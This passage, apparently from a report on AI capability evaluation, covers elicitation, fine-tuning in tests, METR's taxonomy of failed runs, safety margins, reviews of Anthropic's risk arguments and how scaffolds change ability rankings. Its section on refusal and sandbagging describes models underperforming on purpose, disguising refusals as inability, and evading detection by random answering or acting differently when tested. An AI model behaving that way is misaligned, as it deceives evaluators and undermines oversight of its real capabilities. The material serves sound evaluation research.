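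The made-up calendar is also useful when testers have no control model, as outside testers usually won't. If the tested model reaches 81 per cent on the real calendar and 14 per cent on the made-up one, it probably already knew something about the real one. This is weaker evidence than a comparison with a control model, because the two calendars may differ in difficulty in ways the tester hasn't noticed. Testers should repeat either comparison with several different sets of 20 examples, because training on small sets can be erratic.

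Even a good control cannot rule out a borderline case, in which the tested model knew the names of the months and the date on which the year began but had never combined them to convert a date. The examples would then have taught it the last step, much as the models in Donoway and colleagues' experiments learned a task quickly once they had the related multiplication skill. In that case, it would be accurate to say that the model had most of what the task requires and needed only 20 examples to learn the rest.

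### When fine-tuning belongs in the test

A test should include fine-tuning when the people the claim is about could fine-tune the model themselves, as they can if its weights have been published or stolen. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on the company's servers, where the company can inspect the training examples and refuse some of them. A test of what these customers could do should use the same service with the same restrictions.

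In all these cases, whether fine-tuning uncovers an ability or teaches it hardly matters for safety. A criminal who can make a model dangerous with 2,000 examples will not care whether the model already had the ability. As with other kinds of help, testers should limit the training to what the people in question could afford and obtain.

OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI used malicious fine-tuning to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned versions performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the company's "High" risk level in both areas. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased the biological capabilities available.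 OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also reports that the larger model did not reach the High level even after this training, and the results contributed to the decision to release it.

A test of whether a bank's chatbot can answer mortgage questions should not include fine-tuning unless the bank intends to fine-tune the model.

The hardest case is a model that users can reach only through prompts. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model possesses an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. This definition deliberately excludes abilities that only fine-tuning can bring out. Fine-tuning a private copy is still useful, because if 20 examples bring out an ability, one of the model's many users may eventually find a prompt that does the same. The tester should treat the result as a warning and look harder for such a prompt, but report the scores before and after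 fine-tuning separately.

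## What a failed test shows and how to report it

If a model repairs a bug it has never seen, and nothing in the setup revealed the repair, it can repair that bug. Results with other prompts and scaffolds can't change this. A failure shows much less, because the model may succeed with a prompt, scaffold or budget that nobody has tried.

Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, success under one set of conditions is enough to establish an ability, but no list of failures covers every set. The success can't come from a lucky guess, a memorised answer or a loophole in the scoring. It also has to match the claim. Repairing one bug shows that the model can repair that bug, but a claim about bugs in general needs reliable success on many.

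A failed test is evidence that a model lacks an ability, and its strength depends on how likely the test was to reveal the ability if the model had it. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has some ability. If the model has it, a quick test would reveal it 20 per cent of the time and a thorough test 80 per cent of the time. The probability that the model has the ability drops only to 44 per cent if it fails the quick test, but to 17 per cent if it fails the thorough one. In practice nobody knows these detection rates, so testers have to argue for them by describing how hard they tried to bring out the ability.

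METR (2026) ran into the asymmetry when it tested Claude Mythos 5 before the model's release. It chose 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on what the model could do. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had solved, which showed that it could do them. It also sometimes failed, for instance by misinterpreting subtle instructions in difficult tasks. But METR could not get an upper limit from these results, and concluded that it would need to develop more hard tasks to find one by testing alone.

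### Sorting failures by their cause

A failure is more informative once the tester knows its cause. METR's March 2024 guidelines distinguish three kinds of cause and prescribe a different treatment for each.

| Kind of failure | Examples | On the development set | On the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious: has an easy remedy that works for nearly all tasks | The scaffold cuts off the instructions; the model refuses on ethical grounds; it submits an unchecked answer with most of its budget left | Remedy every one | Remedy it and rerun, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success |
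| Real: has no obvious remedy | The model reasons wrongly about a tricky technical concept; it loses track of information from early in the transcript | Make a good-faith effort to remove it | Leave it as a failure |
| Trade-off: has an easy remedy for these tasks that may cause trouble on others | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens; it writes summaries that are too short | Remedy at least the five most important types, or decide to patch them | Leave it as a failure, or patch it if that was the decision |

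The name "real" is a little misleading, because a real failure does not prove that the model is unable to do the task. METR says that such a failure may reflect a limit of the model, but may also occur because a better scaffold would take a lot of work to design.

METR suggests recognising a spurious habit by asking whether an attentive person with no knowledge of the subject could spot and correct it, and whether it keeps recurring in the same direction. For example, a model has such a habit if it always assumes its tasks are easier than they are, but it has a real weakness if its estimates of how many tokens an approach will need are sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

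The line between a spurious failure and a trade-off can be fine. An agent that abandons the calendar bug after ten minutes, with most of its budget left, fails spuriously, but dropping one approach too quickly is a trade-off in METR's scheme. A tester could tell the agent to persist, but it might then spend its whole budget on an approach that would never work.

The tester looks for causes of failure on the development set, addresses them, and runs the model again. This cycle ends when no spurious failures remain and the tester has addressed all the major types of failure, or when the tester has addressed the five most important causes and new types keep appearing. A serious attempt to fix a real failure counts as addressing it, even if the attempt doesn't work. Without some limit the tester might never reach the test set, though the number five looks arbitrary.

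After the final runs, METR wants testers to read every transcript in which the agent fell short of the best score and write down why it did. Someone outside the team can then review the testers' decisions to confirm that no failure counted against the model was spurious, and that the testers did the required work on any type of failure they had already seen on the development set.

Some patterns in the scores can also indicate a problem with the test. If a model often fails easy tasks, the elicitation is probably at fault. If six runs of one task score 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, the instructions may be ambiguous or the scaffold may sometimes crash. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests that the testers fitted the setup to the development tasks. METR recommends applying the whole procedure to a well-known model to check that its score is close to what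 is expected.

In the closing declaration, the testers say only that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically. This can be true even if another team tries 100 strategies and finds one that brings a large gain within a week. The testers also declare that any allowance they made for later improvement is large enough. Others can check this afterwards by comparing the forecast with what the model turns out to do.

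METR had not tested experimentally whether the three kinds of failure form natural groups or respond to elicitation as it expected. Two careful testers could classify the same failure differently, so it is important to publish the classification as well as the score.

### Ten failed runs

In a hypothetical example, a model tries to repair 20 bugs, once each, and fails on ten. The tester has already finished work on the development set and decided to leave any remaining trade-offs as failures.

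| Run | What went wrong | Kind | What the tester does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The scaffold cut off half the crash report | Spurious | Mends the scaffold and reruns | Success |
| 2 | The model refused because the program handles medical records | Spurious | Reruns with a version trained to refuse less | Success |
| 3 | The model wrote that it could not run code, although it had a command line | Spurious | Adds a general reminder about tools and reruns | Failure: it misunderstands how two programs share a file |
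| 4 | A wrong time limit ended the run | Spurious | Corrects the limit and reruns | Success |
| 5 | The checker rejected a correct repair | Spurious | Corrects the checker | Success |
| 6 | The model's summary left out the name of the faulty file | Trade-off | Nothing | Failure |
| 7 | The model checked every step and ran out of tokens | Trade-off | Nothing | Failure |
| 8 | The model reasoned wrongly about time zones | Real | Nothing | Failure |
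| 9 | The model forgot a requirement it had read at the start | Real | Nothing | Failure |
| 10 | The model lacked a fact about one obscure file format | Real | Nothing | Failure |

The raw score is 10 out of 20, or 50 per cent. Four of the failures turn into successes, raising the score to 70 per cent. If the tester had decided during development to patch trade-offs, and runs 6 and 7 had then succeeded, the score would be 80 per cent.

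METR also lets testers count a spurious failure as a success without rerunning it. That would give a success rate of 75 per cent if the two trade-offs were left alone, or 85 per cent if both were patched and succeeded. Rerunning is better when time allows, because removing one obstacle can reveal another. In run 3, the second obstacle was a fault in the model's own reasoning.

No version of the procedure allows the tester to rescue run 10 by supplying the missing fact, because only that task needs it.

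Rerunning also gives the model a second chance if the tester has misjudged the cause. If the five supposedly spurious failures were ordinary ones, and the model succeeds on half its runs, repeating them would add 2.5 successes on average, raising the score by 12.5 points without any change in the model's ability.

The successes should be examined too, because a checker that rejects one correct repair may accept a wrong one elsewhere. METR is stricter about discarding successes than failures. After a success, it recommends altering and rerunning the task only if the code contains a clear bug or if people who repeat the task now find it much easier than before. Otherwise, a company hoping to show that its model is harmless could explain away inconvenient successes. This strictness makes sense in a test for dangerous abilities, but a firm that wants to buy a bug-fixing agent should have someone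 examine the ten successes as closely as the ten failures.

### Refusal, low effort and sandbagging

In runs 2 and 3, the model initially did not attempt the repair. Such failures are evidence of neither inability nor hidden ability.

Refusals are usually the easiest to recognise, because the model writes that it won't do the task. But some are worded as inability, as when a model with a working browser writes that language models can't use the internet. The best check is to run the task on a helpful-only version of the model. Until someone has done that, the only accurate description is "the model refused", not "the model could do it but won't", because its ability to do the task hasn't been tested.

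Low effort leaves traces in the transcript. The model may do the first part of a task and suggest that someone else finish it, or write instructions for a repair without making the repair. It may also stop with most of its tokens unused. Stopping early is ambiguous, though, because a model will also stop early when it correctly recognises that it is stuck. The tester can tell the model how many tokens remain, ask it to continue, and see whether the score rises. If the model then uses those tokens on sensible attempts and keeps failing at the same step, inability becomes a better explanation than low effort.

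Sandbagging is harder to identify because the output may look like an honest mistake. One warning sign is a score well below chance. On 40 questions with four options each, guessing gives ten right answers on average, and the chance of getting two or fewer is about 1 in 1,000. A model that scores two probably has information about the right answers and is avoiding them. But a score below chance can also have an innocent cause, as with the small model that had apparently stopped using "yes" to mean "positive" when it classified film reviews.

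Tests of related abilities are often more revealing. If a model writes excellent network software but can't correct a three-line script in a hacking test, the tester should ask why. The tester should also ask why if performance drops suddenly from one stage of training to the next, or recovers greatly after fine-tuning on a few examples, although models that weren't sandbagging can improve that way too. A model's written reasoning sometimes mentions an intention to do badly, which is strong evidence of sandbagging, but many cases may leave no such record.

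The absence of these signs is only weak evidence against sandbagging. A model could avoid a suspiciously low score by answering at random, or lower all its related scores together. It might also behave differently when its input looks like a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that its models may be aware of being evaluated more often than the company believes. Testers can try their methods on a password-locked model, but a method that detects the lock may still miss subtler sandbagging. Testers can often establish that a refusal caused a failure, but they can seldom show more than that sandbagging is unlikely.

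### Allowing for later improvements

A model that fails a test under the best current elicitation may still pass it later, because people write better scaffolds and the developer may train the model further. To allow for such changes, the tester adds a safety margin to the measured score before comparing it with the level that would call for action.

Suppose a developer will add safeguards once a model can do 60 per cent of a set of dangerous tasks. The model scores 44 per cent, and the next test is six months away. With three earlier models, better prompts and scaffolds added 6, 9 and 18 points in the six months after testing. Adding the average gain of 11 points gives 55, so the developer would not add safeguards yet. Adding the largest gain gives 62, so it would add them now. If missing a danger would do far more harm than adding unnecessary safeguards, the larger margin is the sensible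 choice. Three earlier models are also too few to show how large the next gain could be.

A margin in percentage points works badly near zero. One model may fail all 25 tasks because it makes no progress on any of them, while another finds every security flaw but can't quite write the input that triggers it. Both score zero, yet a slightly better scaffold might bring the second model close to 100 per cent. Recording how far each run got, or including easier versions of the tasks, helps the tester tell these models apart. The margin also shouldn't cover improvements the score already includes. A tester who has repaired all the spurious failures needs a smaller margin than one who reports the raw score.

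METR did early work on the size of such gains with GPT-4. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites METR's 2024 findings as showing that, on certain agentic tasks, differences in elicitation mattered much more than model version. That is a good reason to include a margin, but the findings don't show how large it should be now, because GPT-4 had no reasoning mode and testers had to add much of the tool-use training that today's models come with.

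### How much can rest on limited capability

Weak evidence that a model cannot do something matters because important conclusions can depend on it. In its August report, Anthropic argued that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models being misaligned, meaning that their aims or behaviour conflict with what people intend. The argument's first claim is that the models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", that is, to be able to do much without being noticed. Anthropic concedes in the report that these capabilities might be stronger than it believes.

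Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

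If most of the reassurance about a model comes from its limited capability, being wrong about that capability removes most of the reassurance. Mythos 5 was one of the main models in Anthropic's report, and in June METR had been unable to find its upper limit even with its hardest tasks. METR still thought the model probably could not "fully and reliably automate R&D for frontier projects spanning multiple weeks". It based this judgement on the tests, trends, earlier models and some information from Anthropic, and said a more confident judgement would take more time and evidence.

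METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November, after METR had received extensive non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Both can be true, since models are supposed to reach an early-warning threshold before the risk becomes high. But these conclusions leave less room for error than a finding that the models were far below the threshold.

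In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with the report partly because Claude Opus 4 had limited capabilities. In May 2026, METR (2026) accepted that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research with catastrophic results was very low, but it based this on later evidence that the model wasn't capable enough rather than on the evidence in Anthropic's report. An argument based on limited capabilities has to be made again for each more capable model, whereas good safeguards may still work on the next one.

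### An audit of published tests

Academic papers also report what AI can't do, usually with less information about the test conditions. Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, a large research database, for papers on language models dated between January 2022 and April 2026. Of 112,303 candidates, 18,574 reported a numerical test of at least one named model on an applied task. A language model read the titles and abstracts and recorded which models each paper tested, under what settings, and how broadly it stated its conclusion. The two researchers coded a sample themselves to check these records. They also had the language model extract more details from the full text of 4,766 papers.

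They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5 scores 150, to compare the strongest model each paper tested with the strongest public model on the date of the test. The tested models lagged by a median of 10.45 points, which is roughly 30 per cent more than Claude Opus 4.5's lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The median lag grew by about 4 points a year. In early 2026, the strongest model a paper tested was still most often GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

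The size of the gap is less certain than these figures suggest. Only 18.4 per cent of the full texts gave the date of the test, and for the other papers Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication. If the assumed delay is a year instead, the median gap falls to 3.83 points. The median was 3.52 points among the 746 papers that stated the date and tested a model with an index score. Those papers may differ from the rest in other ways, but much of the headline gap could come from the assumption about dates.

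Any paper that tests something other than the best public model will also have some gap. This isn't always a fault, since a hospital that uses GPT-4o, for example, needs to know how well that model works.

The missing settings are a more serious problem. Of the papers that tested a model capable of reasoning, 2.2 per cent stated in the abstract whether reasoning was on. Full texts are a fairer basis because abstracts are short, but only 21.2 per cent of full texts did so. Of the full texts on models that can use tools, 5.6 per cent stated whether the model had any. Gringras and Salahshoor could check every applicable setting in 3,052 papers, and 36 of those papers reported them all.

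To illustrate how such omissions might add up, they start with Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. They then apply nine downgrades, including the loss of reasoning, tools and a good scaffold, and end at 9.9 per cent. Only three of the nine reductions come from direct comparisons on the benchmark, and each of those also involves a switch to an older model, so the total drop does not measure the effect of bad elicitation on a single model.

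About half the abstracts (52.5 per cent, plus or minus roughly 5 points) drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general, and the odds of such a conclusion rose by about 23 per cent a year. Gringras and Salahshoor found no evidence that papers with negative conclusions about AI tend to test especially weak models. After adjusting for field and year, the gap was 0.29 points smaller in those papers than in papers with positive conclusions, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

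They did not repeat any of the tests with newer models, so they can't say how many conclusions would change, and they write that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". They don't know why researchers chose particular models, but suggest publication delays and the cost of access as possible reasons. An unreported setting may have been a good one. Their search probably found only about 60 per cent of the relevant papers in the areas where they checked its coverage, and a single index can't capture every strength of a specialised model.

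### What a report should include

Several groups have written checklists for research with AI. The checklists overlap but are meant for different kinds of study, as Gringras and Salahshoor's comparison shows.

| Checklist | Kind of study | Length, where given |
|---|---|---|
| CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI | Clinical trials of AI, and plans for such trials | |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Models that predict clinical outcomes | 19 main items, 50 subitems |
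| DECIDE-AI | Early tests of systems that support clinical decisions | |
| STARD-AI | Accuracy of AI in diagnosis | |
| MI-CLEAR-LLM | Language models in medicine | |
| Baltes and colleagues' checklist | Software engineering research that uses language models | 8 items |
| REFORMS | Science that relies on machine learning | 32 items |
| VERSIO-AI | Any published claim about what a model can do | 13 items |

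Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a checklist for reporting the exact model version, test date, reasoning mode, tools, scaffold, prompting method and sampling settings. They would prefer to see these items added to other checklists, so that researchers don't have to fill in two forms. MI-CLEAR-LLM already includes several of the items.

A checklist doesn't guarantee that researchers report what it asks for. Ko and colleagues (2025) applied MI-CLEAR-LLM to 159 papers in leading medical journals. Of these, 96.9 per cent named the model version, but only 49.1 per cent gave the exact prompt, 15.1 per cent dealt with the randomness of the outputs, and 6.3 per cent stated whether the model had web access. Gringras and Salahshoor therefore want journals to enforce their checklist and funders to make grants conditional on disclosure. They also ask funders to provide access to models, which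 would help with the cost of testing newer ones.

In addition to the configuration, a report of a failed test should give the token budget, the number of attempts, and the causes of the failures, including how many were refusals or empty answers. It should also say what the testers tried on the development set and which final runs they repeated, with the score before and after. If a paper claims that a certain kind of user could not succeed, it should explain how the elicitation matches that user's skill and money.

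### Rewriting a claim that is too broad

Suppose a study titled "AI cannot diagnose rare diseases" tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on 120 unpublished case summaries written by doctors. The researchers used one prompt, with no tools or worked examples, and asked about each case once. The model named the correct disease in 42 cases. In another 20, it named no disease and advised the patient to see a doctor.

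Every part of the title goes beyond this evidence. The title refers to AI in general, but the researchers tested only one small model. "Cannot" covers prompts and tools they never tried. "Diagnose" suggests questioning and examining a patient, but the model only read a summary in which a doctor had already selected the relevant facts. We can learn little about medical ability from the 20 answers that named no disease, and 42 of the other 100 were correct.

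The study supports a claim like this:

> In February 2026, GPT-4o mini named the correct disease in 42 of 120 written summaries of rare-disease cases (35 per cent; 95 per cent interval 27 to 44). We asked once per case, with one prompt and no tools or worked examples. The model named no disease in 20 cases. We did not test other models or other ways of using this one.

This is enough to persuade a clinic not to use GPT-4o mini in this way. To draw a conclusion about the best current models, the researchers would have to test several of them with reasoning on, access to medical literature, and prompts tuned on separate cases. If all of these failed too, the researchers could report that "none of the five models we tested could reliably name the disease, even with a search tool and tuned prompts." That would be a strong result, and readers would still know which conditions they could change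 to try to overturn it.

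## Whether abilities stay the same across configurations

The statement that GPT-4o mini named the disease in 42 of 120 cases, with one prompt and no tools, is safe because it covers a single configuration. But a clinic may want to know how the model would perform in a different one. Suppose the model names 35 per cent of the diseases with that prompt, 45 per cent with worked examples and 60 per cent with a search tool, and the clinic plans to use a fourth setup. The clinic may be able to predict the fourth score if the first three all depend on one lasting feature of the model. Otherwise, the scores describe three different systems, and the clinic needs to test the fourth setup.

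The model's weights are the same in all three cases, but they produce its failures as much as its successes. Unchanged weights are therefore no evidence of a lasting ability to diagnose diseases in particular.

### A stable competence

Linguists have long explained varying performance by distinguishing it from competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language. Noam Chomsky made these terms standard in 1965. For example, most English speakers stumble over "The vase the boy the dog chased dropped broke." With pen and paper, they can work out that the dog chased the boy, who dropped the vase, which broke. They performed poorly at first because they ran out of working memory, even though they knew the grammar.

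Millière and Rathkopf apply this distinction to language models in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (2024; published in a journal as Rathkopf and Millière 2026). They define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. Test conditions are seldom ideal, so a model's scores can vary while its competence stays the same. For example, a task may make demands unrelated to the ability being tested, or the model may have too little computation to finish.

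Another process inside the network may interfere. Researchers have seen this in small networks that learn modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 is 2. After such a network learns a general method for adding, answers it memorised earlier can still cause errors on new sums. Its scores improve once further training removes the memorised answers.

Harding and Sharadin's conditional analysis similarly implies that if a model reliably succeeds at a task when it tries under some conditions, it also has the ability under all other conditions.

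It is hard to decide which of a task's demands are irrelevant to the ability being tested. Some language models did as well as people on puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" They did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the model to count positions, which it does badly without a Python interpreter. Millière and Rathkopf agree with Webb and colleagues. They regard a demand as irrelevant if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability.

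That is a reasonable rule, but the tester has to apply it before seeing the results. Otherwise the tester could blame every failure on some extra demand and never conclude that a model lacks an ability. It's also not obvious that counting is separate from solving these puzzles. People who solve them must also keep track of how many letters to move, though they can look back at the printed alphabet.

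### Behaviour as competence

Katzir (2023), in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, argues that the distinction between competence and performance applies to people but not to language models. When models fail, "it is their competence that is at fault". People make mistakes because of noise, tiredness or limited memory, and often recover given more time. No such factor comes between what a language model has learned and what it outputs. Given its weights and the text so far, it always computes the same probabilities for the next token, apart from tiny numerical differences.

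Katzir illustrates this with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and a sentence much like the one about the vase. The model misinterpreted the sentence. When it was prompted to think a bit longer, its reply was an apology and the same claim that the sentence was impossible to interpret. GPT-4 seemed to handle such sentences well, and Katzir considers this a difference in competence between the two models.

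The example is weaker than it looks, because GPT-3.5 didn't do any extra work on the sentence before it apologised. Models that do extra work often benefit. Millière and Rathkopf describe a network that can repeat an internal step any number of times before it answers. It had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars "but had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". With the same weights and the same sentence, it gave "jars" a higher probability than "glow sticks" after a few repetitions, but gave the correct answer, "glow sticks", the higher probability after more.

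It also doesn't matter that the network computes the same probabilities every time. A program for sorting lists will fail on every run if the computer has too little memory for the list, even if its sorting method is correct.

Katzir could reply that written reasoning becomes part of the model's input, so the model is only showing what it does with different inputs. This is true of written reasoning, though not of the repeated internal steps. But if competence is just a list of what a model does with each input, it means the same as "behaviour", and the clinic can't use it to predict anything. Katzir's argument is more useful as a demand that anyone who blames a failure on an obstacle identify the obstacle and show that removing it helps.

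### Abilities of the whole system

A more radical view is that only a model in a particular configuration has abilities. The best argument for it is that a language model does nothing without a prompt and a rule for drawing tokens, which are part of its configuration. It therefore has no performance independent of configuration that a configuration could distort.

In *Agentic Large Language Models*, Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) connect this question to an older debate about people. Clark and Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook someone reliably consults can count as part of that person's mind. Similarly, an agent may find its way using a map that its scaffold stores in a file, not in the weights. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, models that had failed to coordinate played reasonably well once researchers added explicit steps for reasoning and checking.

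This view fits the way people use agents, but it has the same problem as the proposal to define a capability by its test protocol. It implies that every change of prompt produces a new system with new abilities, and it gives no reason to expect the new system to resemble the old one. Testers can check this, because if no abilities carried over between scaffolds, a model's results in one would not help predict its results in another.

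### Shifts that do not average out

In classical test theory, the average of many tests approaches a pupil's true ability, because random errors cancel out. Jo and Wilson argue in *Position* that this doesn't work for AI models, because much of the error is systematic. Besides the effect of wording, they add terms for settings such as temperature and for context such as the system prompt:

score = ability + phrasing shift + settings shift + context shift + noise

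A model's score can shift with the wording, the settings, the system prompt and possibly other parts of the configuration. Suppose a model's ability is 70, the wording adds 6 points, the settings subtract 4 and a long system prompt subtracts 12. The model will score about 60. Averaging a thousand runs removes the noise, but the average will still be 10 points below the model's ability.

Adding questions to a benchmark doesn't necessarily help either. Each question usually has only one wording, and the same few people usually write them all in a similar style. If that style suits a model badly, the model will score lower on many of the questions.

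Jo and Wilson assume that the effects of different phrasings average out to zero. This assumption is hard to extend to the rest of the configuration, because there's no reason to think that a search tool hurts a model as often as it helps.

The assumption would be true by definition if "ability" meant the average score over all the ways people use the model. But that average isn't a lasting feature of the model, because it would rise whenever more of the model's users switched on the reasoning mode, even if the weights stayed the same. It may still be just what a company wants to know about its customers' experience.

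Jo and Wilson measured how rewording questions changed the scores of seven small open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used eight tasks, such as finding a rhyme, spotting sarcasm and judging what caused an event. For each question, they drew 20 rewordings from about 150 that a language model and human writers had produced, and shuffled any answer options. They compared each model's average score on the rewordings with its score on the original questions.

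Scores on the original wording differed from the averages over the rewordings by up to 15 percentage points, and not always in the same direction. On the rhyming task, one Llama model scored below its average on the original wording, while a Qwen and a Gemma model scored above theirs. On the task about causes, a smaller Qwen model beat a larger one on the original wording, and a smaller Gemma model beat a larger Gemma model, but the larger models had the higher averages. Since larger models in a family are usually better, this is some evidence that the averages came closer to a real difference between the models.

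In a smaller trial with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, rewording shifted scores by 0 to about 8 points on film recommendations and by somewhat more on graduate-level science questions. These models are now old, and the average scores of stronger models have become less sensitive to ordinary rewording. But the argument about systematic error doesn't depend on how much rewording shifts scores, because tools and scaffolds can shift them much more.

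### Inferring an ability from a pattern of answers

Other theories treat ability as a hidden quantity behind the pattern of right and wrong answers. In item response theory, which underlies many adaptive school tests, the probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = σ(aθ − b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here θ is the ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong from weak candidates. With θ = 1 and a = 1, a model has a 73 per cent chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27 per cent chance on one of difficulty 2. In this theory, equal accuracy doesn't imply equal ability. One of Jo and Wilson's Qwen models was equally accurate at spotting sarcasm and at checking whether any word in a list belonged to a category, but its estimated ability was lower for sarcasm because those questions were easier.

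Cognitive diagnostic models replace the single ability parameter θ with a set of skills. For example, 3 + 4 − 1 requires addition and subtraction. The models separate competence from performance by including a probability that a candidate with both skills slips and a probability that a candidate without them guesses correctly.

But the estimates depend on which skills the researcher includes in the theory. In one analysis, the theory could account for poor film recommendations only by lowering a model's score for social reasoning. When Jo and Wilson used a different theory with an extra skill called world knowledge, that skill accounted for some of the poor recommendations, and the estimates of social reasoning rose markedly, even though the models' answers were the same. Such a theory can therefore summarise answers neatly without giving much reason to believe that the skills in it exist.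 It would give a better reason if it correctly predicted answers under conditions that weren't used to make the estimates.

### Two models in two scaffolds

Suppose a tester has two models try to repair the same bugs, using both a simple scaffold and an elaborate one. The table shows two possible outcomes, with invented percentages of bugs repaired.

| | Simple scaffold | Elaborate scaffold | Gain |
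|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal shift** | | | |
| Model A | 60 | 75 | 15 |
| Model B | 45 | 60 | 15 |
| **Unequal shift** | | | |
| Model A | 60 | 65 | 5 |
| Model B | 45 | 80 | 35 |

With the equal shift, model A is 15 points ahead in both scaffolds. The tester can conclude that A is better at repairing bugs in scaffolds like these, and can guess that it will stay ahead in a similar third one. But neither 60 nor 75 is A's true level. The tester also needs to compare the models in the same scaffold, because A in the simple one and B in the elaborate one would both score 60.

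When the shift is unequal, the scores don't rank the models overall. A is better in one scaffold and B in the other, and both average 62.5. A company can still choose among the four combinations of model and scaffold, and the best is B in the elaborate scaffold. If models are judged under their best conditions, B also has the greater ability, unless the elaborate scaffold is doing the task for it. We can't rule that out from these four scores.

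Two models may also gain different numbers of points only because one is already near the top of the scale. A model that already repairs 95 per cent of the bugs, for example, can't gain 15 points. Statisticians often avoid this problem by using log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures, which has no upper limit.

Real results are rarely as clear as either half of the table. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a small trial of three models and four scaffolds on 15 tasks from tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents.

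| Model | Best scaffold | Worst scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73% | 53% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 40% |

All three models did worst with the same scaffold, ReAct, which looks like a roughly equal shift, though none of the differences between a model's best and worst scaffold was statistically significant. The largest drop was four tasks, and repeating a run could change a score by about two. The GAIA results look more like an unequal shift, since Claude Opus 4.7 depended on the scaffold far more than GPT-5.5 did.

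### How well rankings survive a change of scaffold

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, looked for equal and unequal shifts in 30,859 agent runs from 22 benchmarks. They used generalisability theory, a statistical method that divides the variation in scores by source. An equal shift can't change the order of the models, so the reliability of a ranking depends on the interaction between model and scaffold, meaning how much more some models benefit from a scaffold than others.

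They propose a measure called inter-scaffold reliability, which indicates how far two randomly chosen scaffolds would agree on the order of the models. When there are many tasks, it is approximately

V(model) / (V(model) + V(interaction)),

where V(model) is the variance in performance between models and V(interaction) is the variance due to particular pairings of model and scaffold. If the two variances are equal, the reliability is 0.5. The estimates ranged from 0.151 on one benchmark to 0.852 on another. At the low end, the formula implies that the pairings matter more than five times as much as the models. At the high end, they matter about a sixth as much.

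Rankings of complete systems (fixed pairs of model and scaffold) were much more reliable than rankings of the underlying models, with reliabilities of 0.935 to 0.994 compared with 0.148 to 0.841. This is good evidence for one part of the view that abilities belong to systems. A leaderboard can be almost perfectly reliable for ranking systems and still be a poor guide to the models inside them. But the results don't support the whole view, because on some benchmarks most of the difference between models carries over to another scaffold.

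Adding tasks can't cure a shortage of scaffolds. With n scaffolds and an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of a model ranking can't exceed

V(model) / (V(model) + V(interaction)/n).

If the two variances are equal, reliability can reach at most 0.5 with one scaffold and 0.8 with four. Hardy and colleagues calculate that adding infinitely many similar tasks to the benchmarks in the study would raise reliability by at most about 0.1.

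The estimates are rough, partly because the nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which supplied most of the runs, had only two or three scaffolds each. Hardy and colleagues also count the same weights at two levels of reasoning effort as two models. Some of the variation they attribute to models may therefore come from reasoning effort, which is part of the configuration.

The results of an earlier study, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026), seem more encouraging but are easy to misread. To make agent tests cheaper, Ndzomga looked for a smaller set of tasks that could replace the full benchmark. Ndzomga chose the tasks using results from all scaffolds but one, then tested them on the remaining scaffold. With the best selection method for each benchmark, the agents' ranking on the chosen tasks was close to their ranking on the full set, with a rank correlation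 of 0.92. Predictions of the scores themselves explained only 65 per cent of the variance.

This comparison is between a short test and a long test of the same agents, each in its own scaffold. It suggests that the tasks that separate strong agents from weak ones in some scaffolds also tend to do so in others. Any theory of a stable ability depends on this, because if the difficulty of a task changed with the scaffold, there would be no common scale on which to place the models. The comparison doesn't show that models keep the same ranking when their scaffolds change.

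### Common factors and ability profiles

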